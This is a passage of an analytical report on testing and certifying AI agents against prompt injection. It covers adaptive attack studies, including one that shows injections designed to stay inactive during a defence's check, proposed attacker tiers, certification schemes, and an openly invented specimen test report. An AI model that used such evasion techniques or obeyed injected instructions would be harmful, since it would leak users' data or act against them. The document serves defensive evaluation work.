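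A larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), tested twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the study's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. In the main test of prompt injection, a language model kept rewriting each attack in response to the agent's behaviour, for up to 800 attempts in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, AgentDojo's fixed attack had a success rate of 0%, while the rewritten attacks succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

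Newer models can resist this software much better. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, used it against three versions of the language model Qwen3.6-27B:

| Version of the model | Fixed attack | At least one success in 800 adapted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No special training | 26.9% | 81.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence | 2.2% | 78.8% |
| SecPO, the new defence | 0.0% | 8.8% |

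Meta-SecAlign looks very effective against the fixed attack, cutting its success rate by more than 90%. Chen and colleagues ran adapted attacks on 80 scenarios, which succeeded in 65 without special training, 63 with Meta-SecAlign and seven with SecPO. The main difference in training data is that Meta-SecAlign learns from simple injections made with a template, while SecPO learns from injections that software has strengthened over 240 attempts each.

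Chen and colleagues, who developed the defence, reported the 8.8% and chose the attacks themselves. Nasr and colleagues showed that such results can mean little once another team attacks the same defence. But Chen and colleagues used a much stronger attack than most earlier developers did, so their figure deserves more trust than a 0% measured with a fixed list of attacks.

### Translating the biometric factors

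Most factors that spoof evaluators use have a counterpart in prompt injection, but a test protocol can't control all of them equally well.

| Factor | Counterpart in prompt injection | What a protocol can and can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Time | hours spent on the attack | can fix the hours, but not how well people use them |
| Expertise | skill in writing attacks or building attack software | can fix the software and its version, but not a person's skill |
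| Knowledge of the product | knowledge of the developer's instructions, the tools and the defences | can fix which documents testers receive |
| Access to the product | practice on the same agent | can fix the number of accounts and the feedback testers see |
| Equipment | computing budget | can fix spending or the number of model calls, but not future prices |
| Number of attempts | practice attempts and attempts on the victim's agent | can fix both |

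Time is a better measure of effort for human attackers than for software. A program can make hundreds of attempts at once, so "one hour" means little unless the report also states how much computing the program used.

Expertise is the hardest factor to standardize. Nasr and colleagues compared their automated attack software with people in a competition that had over 500 participants. In 29 scenarios that both attacked, at least one person broke each scenario, while the software broke 20. But the human result combined the efforts of hundreds of people, and the software had only one run at each scenario. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one did better than the software, with a success rate of 75%, and two did worse. The label "tested by human experts" could therefore describe an attack stronger or weaker than the same automated attack. A laboratory could require testers to first break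 a reference agent within a set number of attempts. This would exclude weak testers, although the remaining ones would still differ in skill.

An attacker's knowledge is much easier to control, and it can greatly affect the success rate. MELON, the defence that checks whether an agent acts the same way without the user's task, relies on attackers not knowing how it makes that check. Nasr and colleagues' attack software beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about it. Given MELON's published description, the software succeeded 95% of the time, because it learned to write injections that stayed inactive during the check.

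Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker may see everything inside the model, only the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, or only its finished replies. More access doesn't guarantee a better attack. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that TAP, which uses only the model's replies, succeeded close to 100% of the time in nearly all settings against an undefended Gemini 2.0. A laboratory testing at a high access level should therefore also run attacks that need less access, and report the most successful attack at any of these levels. ISO/IEC's worst-species rule works the same way.

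Researchers disagree about whether tests need to include attackers with complete access to the model. Chen and colleagues leave them out of their main tests because their attacks produce unreadable text that a filter can easily catch. But Zhan and colleagues got past such a filter with a method that produces more readable text. Complete access is also realistic for an open model, which anyone can download.

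A protocol can limit computing by specifying the attack software and the number of model calls, which lets another laboratory repeat the test. It can instead set a spending limit, as iBeta does for mask materials. The test then keeps up with what attackers can afford, but the same limit buys a stronger attack each year.

Practice attempts need a separate count from attempts on the victim's agent. Chen and colleagues also used PISmith, a program that trains a language model to write injections. They allowed it ten attempts per case, but its training had already involved about 15,000 practice attempts (100 examples, 15 attempts each, repeated ten times). On a test of ordinary text tasks with a smaller model, the two attack programs ranked differently depending on the defence:

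| Attack | Attempts per case in the test | Success against Meta-SecAlign | Success against SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting software | 800 | 89.1% | 12.3% |
| PISmith | 10, after training | 95.1% | 7.0% |

A reader who saw only the number of attempts would expect the rewriting software to be the stronger attacker in both columns.

Biometric spoof testing grades effort partly by how hard it is to copy the victim's face, finger or voice. This factor has almost no counterpart in prompt injection, because the attacker often needs to know nothing about the victim.

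### What repeated attempts do to a rate

If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the earlier spoof example, a 7% chance of success on each attempt became about 30% over five attempts. A 0.5% chance, equal to the lowest rate in Gray Swan's competition, becomes 39% over 100 attempts.

It is tempting to apply this formula to any published success rate. In five tests that measured both the rate per attempt and the result of repeated attempts, the formula's answer would have been too high every time:

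| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five injection tasks | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |

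The formula fails here because successes cluster in the scenarios where the agent is weak. Suppose an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. After 100 attempts in each, the attacker will almost certainly have broken the weak scenario and none of the others, so the true figure is about 10% of scenarios. The formula uses the average chance per attempt, 0.5%, and predicts 39%.

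The formula can also far underestimate an attacker's chance of success, because attackers learn from failure. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance at each of the first 50 attempts, then works out from the agent's replies what sort of request it accepts, which raises the chance to 5% for each of the next 50. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 94%, but applying the formula to the early rate gives 39%. The fixed attack on GPT-5 Mini is an extreme case. Its success rate was 0%, so the formula gives a 0% chance for any number of attempts, yet an attacker who adapted succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios, and half of those successes took 58 attempts or fewer.

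Gray Swan's competition shows signs of such learning. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but for several models it rose faster at some point between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and started reusing it.

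Laboratories should therefore measure the effect of repeated attempts instead of calculating it. This takes little extra work, because if testers record which attempt first succeeded in each scenario, one set of runs gives the share of scenarios broken within 1, 10, 100 and 800 attempts. A buyer can then choose the figure that best matches how many attempts an attacker could make.

The report also needs to say how the attempts were divided into runs. The software used by Nasr and colleagues usually made little progress after 100 to 200 attempts, and its results varied widely between runs. They expect several fresh starts to break more scenarios. Eight runs of 100 attempts might therefore be a stronger attack than one run of 800.

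### One locked phone or many readers

A phone allows a spoof attacker only a few attempts before it requires a PIN. Someone who emails injections to one company has a similar but looser limit, because 200 strange messages may attract attention. In both cases, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one success within the attempts available.

An injection on a public web page is different because the attacker writes it once and every agent that visits the page reads it. If 10,000 agents visit and the injection works on 0.5% of them, it hijacks about 50. The chance of at least one success is almost 100%, but it would also be almost 100% if the page hijacked 5,000 agents, so a buyer needs the success rate per agent that reads the page.

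Locking an agent after several failures wouldn't help much, since each agent may see the page only once. The operator of a service with many users could notice the same text reaching all of them and block it, which no single user could do. The figure of 50 victims is only an average. If the agents run the same model with similar instructions, they may all resist or all fail, so the real number could be close to zero or in the thousands.

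Google's email test suits this kind of attack. Shi and colleagues take the most successful injection their software has developed and measure how often it works on 500 conversations the software hasn't seen. They are most concerned about an attack that someone can build with little effort and use against many people at once.

This attacker can also practise in private, because anyone with an account on the same service can test injections on their own agent until one works. The victim's agent then receives only the finished version. A thief can likewise buy the same model of phone and practise with copies of their own face, but still has to make a new fake for each victim.

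### How researchers report effort now

Several published measures could contribute to a grading system. Shi and colleagues describe what each attack can observe and report how many queries to Gemini it needed to build its best injection. They come close to describing an attacker tier, but they grade access and count queries without combining the two into levels of effort.

Nasr and colleagues report the median number of attempts before the first success, which was 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 for GPT-5 Mini, both without added defences. This suggests that GPT-5 Mini was harder to break, but the measure can mislead because it leaves out scenarios that the attack software never broke. When a filter called PIGuard protected GPT-5 Mini, the software broke 49% of scenarios, with a median of 82 attempts in those scenarios. It failed in the other 51% after 800 attempts, so the median over all scenarios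 was above 800. A report should count unbroken scenarios as "more than 800" instead of dropping them.

AISI measures the time experts need to defeat a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold increase in the time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI, gives an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. AISI's testers eventually found a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they examined. Measuring time therefore showed progress that a 100% success rate for every system would have hidden.

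These times are for jailbreaks, so they can't serve as estimates for prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants harmful information, whereas an indirect injection makes the user the victim and may request an action that looks harmless. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that never produced harmful content could still obey an injected instruction to forward an email, because users legitimately ask for that too. Developers may also invest far more in safeguards against biological misuse than in resisting injections. Davies reports that even among jailbreaks, the time varied from 10 minutes for some harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse.

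The method would still work for prompt injection. A laboratory could report that a team of two experts needed six hours to make an agent forward a confidential file, or that they had not succeeded after 40 hours. Another team might be faster, so the result would be most useful for comparing products tested by the same team.

### Three illustrative tiers

The table below combines these measures into three tiers. All the limits are invented, and anyone designing a real scheme would need to test whether they separate attackers usefully.

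| | Tier 1: copied attacks | Tier 2: adapted attacks | Tier 3: purpose-built attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | layman with published texts | proficient person or ready-made attack software | team of experts or specially trained attack software |
| Working time | up to a day | up to a week | up to a month |
| Knowledge | what any user can see | public documents, including descriptions of the defences | the developer's instructions and the full design of the defences |
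| Practice | none | up to 1,000 attempts per scenario, seeing only replies | no fixed limit, with complete access to the model and its filters |
| Computing budget per scenario | none | $50 | $1,000 |
| Attempts on the victim's agent | 1 and 10 | 1, 10 and 100 | 1, 10 and 100 |

An attack belongs to the lowest tier that allows everything it uses. Each tier also includes the attacks from the tiers below it, and the laboratory reports the success rate of the most successful attack family in each tier. A product's reported rate therefore can't fall as the attacker becomes stronger.

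AgentDojo's fixed attack would belong to Tier 1. The rewriting software fits the practice limit of Tier 2. PISmith belongs to Tier 3 because it requires a specially trained attacker, and the attacks that Zhan and colleagues built with complete access belong there too. CAISI's account of its new attacks doesn't include the hours or number of attempts behind them, so the 81% could belong to Tier 2 or Tier 3.

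The tiers would also change how laboratories count successes. Chen and colleagues count a scenario as broken if any of the 800 attempts works. Under the tiers, those attempts would count as practice. The laboratory would then run the successful text again on a fresh copy of the agent, because an injection that worked once may fail the next time, as Gray Swan found when it reran attacks.

Nasr and colleagues would probably object to limiting the attacker. They argue that an evaluation should test whether anyone can break a defence, not how hard it is, and that a defence isn't truly secure if someone can overcome it by running ordinary computers for a day. This is the right standard for a developer who claims to have solved prompt injection, but it is less useful to a buyer choosing between products that experts can all break, because every product gets the same result. Shi and colleagues take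 the more practical view that most defences work by making attacks harder and more expensive. If so, a test should measure how much harder and more expensive a defence makes them.

Effort matters much less for some defences. If an agent plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text, as CaMeL does, an injection can't add an action to the plan, however long the attacker works. Nasr and colleagues left out such defences for this reason. A tiered test of these agents should focus on tasks where the agent has to read the text before deciding what to do.

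### When expert attacks become cheap

The most serious problem with any set of tiers is that software can let anyone use an expert's work. In Gray Swan's competition, 464 people took three weeks to produce 27 strategies. *IterInject* (2026) uses those strategies as the starting point for an automated attacker, in which a language model revises each injection using a diagnosis of why it failed.

Nasr and colleagues' program broke most of the defences, although they noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks it wrote. A Tier 3 attack can therefore move to Tier 2 as soon as someone releases a program that reproduces it. If someone publishes the finished text, the attack moves straight to Tier 1.

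For this reason, a tier describes the effort of finding an attack much better than the effort of using it, which is close to zero once the text is public. A product that resists everything below Tier 3 could become vulnerable to laymen once a Tier 3 attack is published, even though the product and its laboratory result are unchanged.

Automation also helps defenders. Chen and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter model in their main test in only seven hours on eight processors, using strengthened injections that they released. AISI's jailbreak results show that the effort needed to break a model can also rise quickly. A laboratory has no reason to assume that attacks will always take less and less effort relative to defences, but it also can't assume that the balance will stay the same.

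Each tier therefore needs a date, and the laboratory needs to keep a copy of the attack software it used. Suppose attacks from the January version of Tier 2 succeed against a product 2% of the time, and attacks from the October version succeed 15% of the time. The laboratory can rerun the January attacks in October. If they still succeed 2% of the time, the attackers have probably improved, but if they now succeed 15% of the time, the product has probably become weaker.

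Prompt injection tiers would need much more frequent revision than FIDO's levels for spoofs. Gray Swan plans to update its competition every quarter, which would also be a reasonable interval for reviewing the tiers. Until a laboratory reruns its tests with current attack software, an old Tier 2 result is safer to read as Tier 1, because the attacks behind it may now be available to anyone.

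## What would a prompt injection certificate have to say, and who could issue it?

A laboratory could describe a prompt injection test properly by stating the attack families, attacker tiers and dates. A certificate also needs an issuer that buyers trust, a precise description of the product, and a rule linking the result to what the product may do. One private scheme, AIUC-1, already certifies AI agents and includes prompt injection in its tests. The public standards of late 2026 mostly call for developers to test their systems, without setting a maximum attack success rate or defining the attacker.

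### What exists in late 2026

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a US start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, auditors accredited by AIUC check the vendor's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, then reviews the evidence and issues the certificate.

ElevenLabs, a voice AI company, holds an AIUC-1 certificate. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article for the ElevenLabs website, Limebear writes that the company's agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. He says AIUC-1 produces pass and fail rates for each category, but he doesn't give them. A reader can't tell how many of the tests were prompt injections, how many of those succeeded, or how much effort went into them. The article is marketing, and the missing rates may be excellent.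 For a FIDO-certified product, though, anyone can look up the limit on spoof success rates that it has met.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, names indirect prompt injection as a risk and requires developers to test every system they release. Systems must withstand adversarial attacks, but the standard doesn't specify how often they must succeed or against what kind of attacker. It recommends independent testers but doesn't require them. In January 2026, ETSI was still developing the method for checking conformity, according to Wired-Gov.

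A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, may go further. It went out for comment in May 2026 and is meant to help developers of high-risk systems meet the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. It defines indirect prompt injection, and its testing chapter covers attacker knowledge, acceptance criteria and the events that trigger a test. It also lets developers use alternative measures, with a justification, when a technique isn't reasonably attainable, so two conforming products could have quite different protection. The AI Act refers to future benchmarks and measurement methods, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) connects the Act's legal wording with the terms machine learning researchers use.

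HITRUST, whose framework companies use to certify their information security, requires red teaming or similar tests before a company deploys a new AI model and at least once a year afterwards. In the US, CAISI measures attack success rates but doesn't issue certificates. It has published its additions to the AgentDojo benchmark, including tasks in which the attacker tries to make the agent run a malicious program, steal files in bulk or send personalised phishing emails.

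| | Attack success rate | Attacker | Who tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | measured, but ElevenLabs doesn't publish it | simulations modelled on real incidents | AIUC, with auditors checking controls |
| ETSI's baseline standard | no limit | not defined | developers and operators, preferably with independent testers |
| CEN-CENELEC draft | has a clause on acceptance criteria | has a clause on attacker knowledge | still in draft |
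| HITRUST | no limit | not defined | the company seeking certification |
| CAISI | measured, with no limit | existing and newly adapted attacks | CAISI, with the UK's AISI for the new attacks |

### Testing the model or the whole agent

A certificate for the model alone would be a poor guide to the product, because safeguards made a large difference in Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8. AIUC likewise argues that a test of the underlying model can't establish whether a particular deployment has adequate controls. Its description of an agent includes the model version, the developer's instructions, filters, memory, tools, permissions and the points where a person must approve an action.

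Customers configure agents differently, which complicates certification. An agent with ten optional tools has 1,024 possible combinations of tools, and no laboratory will test them all. A laboratory could test the agent with every tool switched on and certify any smaller set, provided the filters stay the same, because removing a tool usually leaves an attacker with fewer options. If a customer connected a new tool, such as one for making payments, the certificate would no longer cover the agent.

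A separate certificate for the model could still save work, much as FIDO certifies fingerprint readers that manufacturers build into phones. Limebear reports that companies building on ElevenLabs' platform already start with up to 75% of AIUC-1's requirements met, and that the Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks. Reusing certification work makes sense for controls that all customers share, but each agent's attack success rate also depends on its own tools and data.

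A vendor can exploit a vague description of the product. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. A company could certify a cautious agent and display the badge while selling a more powerful one. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

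The laboratory should also test the agent's permissions separately. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, recommends bypassing the model and sending forged requests to the program that authorises actions. If that program lets an agent email anyone and only the model's instructions forbid it, an injection may override the restriction. Together with a test of the whole agent, this would give a buyer two results, just as spoof laboratories can test PAD alone and as part of the full system.

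### When an update voids the result

Agents change more often than phones do. The developer may reword the instructions, a provider may replace the model, and the agent's memory may grow every day. AIUC says each of these should prompt a new assessment, as should changes to permissions, data sources, hosting and the threats the agent faces. Repeating the whole test each time would be impractical, so AIUC prefers to reassess only the affected parts if the vendor can show that the rest is unchanged.

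ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again, but doesn't define "major". A certificate could use more specific rules:

| Change | Consequence |
|---|---|
| new model, new tool that can send, delete or pay, or a removed filter | certificate ends until the agent passes a full test |
| reworded instructions, updated filter or new source of documents | laboratory reruns its stored attacks |
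| new colours or menus that don't affect approvals | none |

Rerunning stored attacks on a new version of an agent takes little effort, but those attacks were adapted to the old version. A new filter might stop all of them, yet an attacker might get around it with a few hours' work. A rerun can therefore show that an agent has become weaker, but not that it is still as strong against new attacks.

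The rerun also has to include enough attempts to detect a change in the success rate. Suppose an update raises the true rate from 2% to 5%. With 100 independent attempts before and after, the laboratory would expect about two successes and then five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 attempts each time, it would expect about 20 and then 50, which would be much stronger evidence that the rate had risen.

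A company that uses a model over the internet may not know when the provider has changed it, because the model's name can stay the same. ETSI requires operators to tell users before updating a model, and recommends that developers support operators through measures such as versioned access. A prompt injection certificate would need to require a fixed model version, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the customer's agent was the one the laboratory tested.

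A certificate needs an expiry date even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers improve. AIUC-1 certificates last 12 months, with technical tests every quarter. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results. When ETSI (2026) announced its specification for continuous assessment, it called audits at a single point in time "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change. The specification, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), relies on automated checks. These are suitable for stored attacks and attack software, but not for tests that need human experts.

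### Keeping attacks secret and results comparable

If laboratories use the same attacks, their results are easier to compare, but a developer that obtains the attacks can train its model to resist them. Biometrics hasn't resolved this conflict. FIDO's laboratories send vendors their recipes for fakes in advance, while NIST kept its selection of fakes secret.

Attacks are harder to keep secret in prompt injection testing because, when an agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can record every attack that reaches it. A contract could forbid the vendor from training on those records, but the laboratory would struggle to check whether the vendor complied. The laboratory should therefore assume that an attack is no longer secret after its first use against a vendor's product.

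A certifier could combine three sources of attacks. Every laboratory would run a public collection to test whether the agent resists known attacks. The certifier would also supply a secret collection, then publish and replace it after three months. Each laboratory would also adapt attacks to the product, because neither collection can test how the agent copes with an attacker who learns from its replies.

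The success of adapted attacks depends on the team's skill, so the certifier needs a way to compare teams. It could keep several reference agents built on open models, which laboratories can run on their own computers without revealing attacks to a vendor. Suppose one team breaks 60 of 100 scenarios on these agents and another breaks 25. If the weaker team reports a 3% success rate for one product and the stronger team reports 6% for another, the 3% isn't good evidence of a safer product. The certifier could require every team to break at least 50 of the reference scenarios before testing anything else. It shouldn't use the reference scores to adjust the 3% upwards, because an attack that works on one model may fail on another.

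Laboratories also need to agree on what they leave out. OWASP recommends setting minimum coverage before the test and reporting every untested category of threat. If a certificate doesn't list these categories, a buyer might assume that it covers injections hidden in images when the laboratory tested only text.

### Who accredits the tester, and who pays

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance that depends on them. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He compares it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. One of these auditors is the British Standards Institution (unrelated to Germany's BSI), which checks a company's policies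 and operational controls, according to its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed. This argument is reasonable for losses the insurance covers, but weaker for harm that nobody traces to the agent, or that falls on people who can't claim, such as a stranger whose private email the agent leaks. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence".

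Vendors pay under both AIUC-1 and FIDO, but FIDO doesn't run the attacks and its laboratories can't issue certificates. FIDO still lets vendors choose and pay their laboratories, so a prompt injection scheme could go further by collecting a fixed fee from each vendor and assigning the laboratory itself.

Shared funding has some precedent. The UK's AISI helped fund a competition in which people attacked AI agents, and it reviewed all the appeals, according to Gray Swan, which ran the competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors, and the prizes came to $171,800. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes its own work with Gray Swan, AISI and several developers. Government bodies could play a similar part in certification by supplying secret attacks and settling disputes.

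National accreditation bodies could check whether laboratories are competent. Some are already studying AI. Staff of the German Accreditation Body, for example, helped write *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026). But an accreditor needs an agreed test method to check laboratories against, and prompt injection doesn't yet have an equivalent of ISO/IEC 30107-3. Once it does, an industry body like FIDO seems the most practical issuer, because it could set pass marks and update them faster than an international standards committee.

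### The objection that any bypass is a failure

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of prompt injections, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". An attacker can try many texts and reuse the ones that work. If a filter stops 95% of attacks, someone with 100 different texts can expect about five to get through.

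Web developers can reasonably demand more because SQL injection, unlike prompt injection, has a complete fix. A company that blocked 95% of SQL injections instead of using that fix would be careless.

Under Common Criteria, a product fails if a single "golden fake" reliably fools it. An average attack success rate can hide a similarly reliable prompt injection, and texts that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's competition often worked again. A certificate should therefore also report how often the most reliable injection works on fresh copies of the agent.

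David C also distrusts products that claim to stop prompt injection, but he doesn't demand a perfect defence. He wants builders to limit the damage from successful attacks as well, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice where a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. On this view, a low attack success rate is useful only if the agent's actions are also limited.

### Do agents have a PIN and a restricted class?

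Biometrics offers a reply to Willison's objection. Android tolerates imperfect face recognition because weaker classes of biometric can't approve payments and the phone requires a PIN after repeated failures. An attack success rate could be tolerable for an agent too, if the rate determined what the agent may do and an independent safeguard protected the rest.

The nearest equivalent of the PIN is a person who approves important actions. This backup is weaker because an injection can influence both the agent's action and its explanation, whereas a photograph of a phone's owner doesn't help a thief guess the PIN. The agent might describe an email to a criminal as a reply to a colleague. Ordinary software, not the model, should therefore show the user the actual recipient, attachments or payment. Even then, some people will approve requests out of habit. AIUC-1 doesn't guarantee human approval,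 since AIUC treats approval of sensitive actions as optional in its example of an agent that issues refunds.

An agent could stop acting after several blocked requests, as a phone limits failed attempts to unlock it. David C advises operators to watch for failed tool calls, which may come from an attacker refining an injection. Neither measure will catch attackers who practise on their own accounts.

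Agents have a closer equivalent of the restricted class. David C endorses a suggestion, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model reading someone else's text should keep only the privileges that the text's author would have. An agent that opened a stranger's email could then summarise it but couldn't forward the user's files. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) discusses another version, the Agents Rule of Two, which lets an agent combine at most two of three abilities in a session: reading untrusted text, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or contacting outsiders. The rule still leaves risks, because an agent with no access to private data could delete public files on a stranger's instructions.

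Ordinary software can enforce these restrictions, so a laboratory can hold them to Willison's standard. If a single forged request gets past the permission checks, the agent should fail the test. An attack success rate above zero would be acceptable only for the model, which decides what to request within its permissions.

How much harm a given rate allows depends on those permissions. Suppose 1,000 customers send injections to a shop's agent and 2% obtain a refund they aren't owed. The shop loses at most £1,000 if each refund is limited to £50, but could lose £100,000 if the limit is £5,000. One pass mark also shouldn't cover every action, because some successful injections do more harm than others. The tasks in CAISI's tests ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program, and running the program was among the tasks that often succeeded.

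The reply from biometrics is much weaker for an agent that needs broad access to be useful. An email assistant has to read strangers' messages, search private ones and send replies, so it needs all three abilities in the Rule of Two. Nobody can undo the disclosure of a confidential contract or limit the damage the way a shop caps refunds. If such an agent can send without approval, Willison's objection still applies, and a low attack success rate isn't enough to justify a certificate.

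### A specimen report for an email agent

The agent, names, dates and numbers in the report below are invented. It uses the illustrative Tier 2, in which an attacker adapts injections with ready-made software. The upper bounds are one-sided 95% bounds and assume the scenarios are independent.

| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Product | MailHelper 4.1 |
| Target of evaluation | model version of 3 August 2026, instructions 12, filter 2.3; tools to read, search, draft and send |
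| Test | completed 14 September 2026, with the third-quarter attack collection |
| Attacker | Tier 2: up to 1,000 practice attempts and $50 of computing per scenario |
| Attack families | 8, with 100 scenarios each, in messages and attachments |
| Definition of success | agent asks to send private information to the attacker, whether or not the user would approve |
| Worst family, 1 attempt | 2 of 100 scenarios; upper bound 6% |
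| Worst family, 10 attempts | 4 of 100 scenarios; upper bound 9% |
| Worst family, 100 attempts | 7 of 100 scenarios; upper bound 13% |
| All families, 10 attempts | 11 of 800 scenarios (1.4%) |
| Most reliable injection | worked on 38 of 100 fresh copies in its scenario |
| Forged requests accepted by the permission checks | 0 of 5,000 |
| Honest tasks failed | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%), compared with 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) without added defences |
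| Pass marks | worst family's upper bound no higher than 10% for 10 attempts; no forged requests accepted; honest-task failures below 8% |
| Permitted uses | summarising and drafting; sending after the user approves the recipient, text and attachments on a separate screen |
| Prohibited uses | payments, password resets, automatic forwarding |
| Not tested | images, audio, long-term memory, links to other agents |
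| Expiry | 14 December 2026, or earlier if the model changes, the vendor removes the filter, or the agent gains a tool that can send, delete or pay |
| Laboratory and payment | laboratory assigned by the certifier; fixed fee from the vendor |

The computing budget for the attacks could reach $40,000 (800 scenarios at $50 each), excluding staff costs. Even so, MailHelper passes only narrowly. One more success within ten attempts in the worst family would have raised that family's upper bound to just over 10%, and MailHelper would have failed.

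A vendor would probably prefer to advertise the 1.4%, but the 38% matters more to a user, because an attacker who finds that injection can make the approval screen appear in more than a third of attempts in that scenario. Whether the private information then leaves the mailbox depends on whether the user reads the screen.
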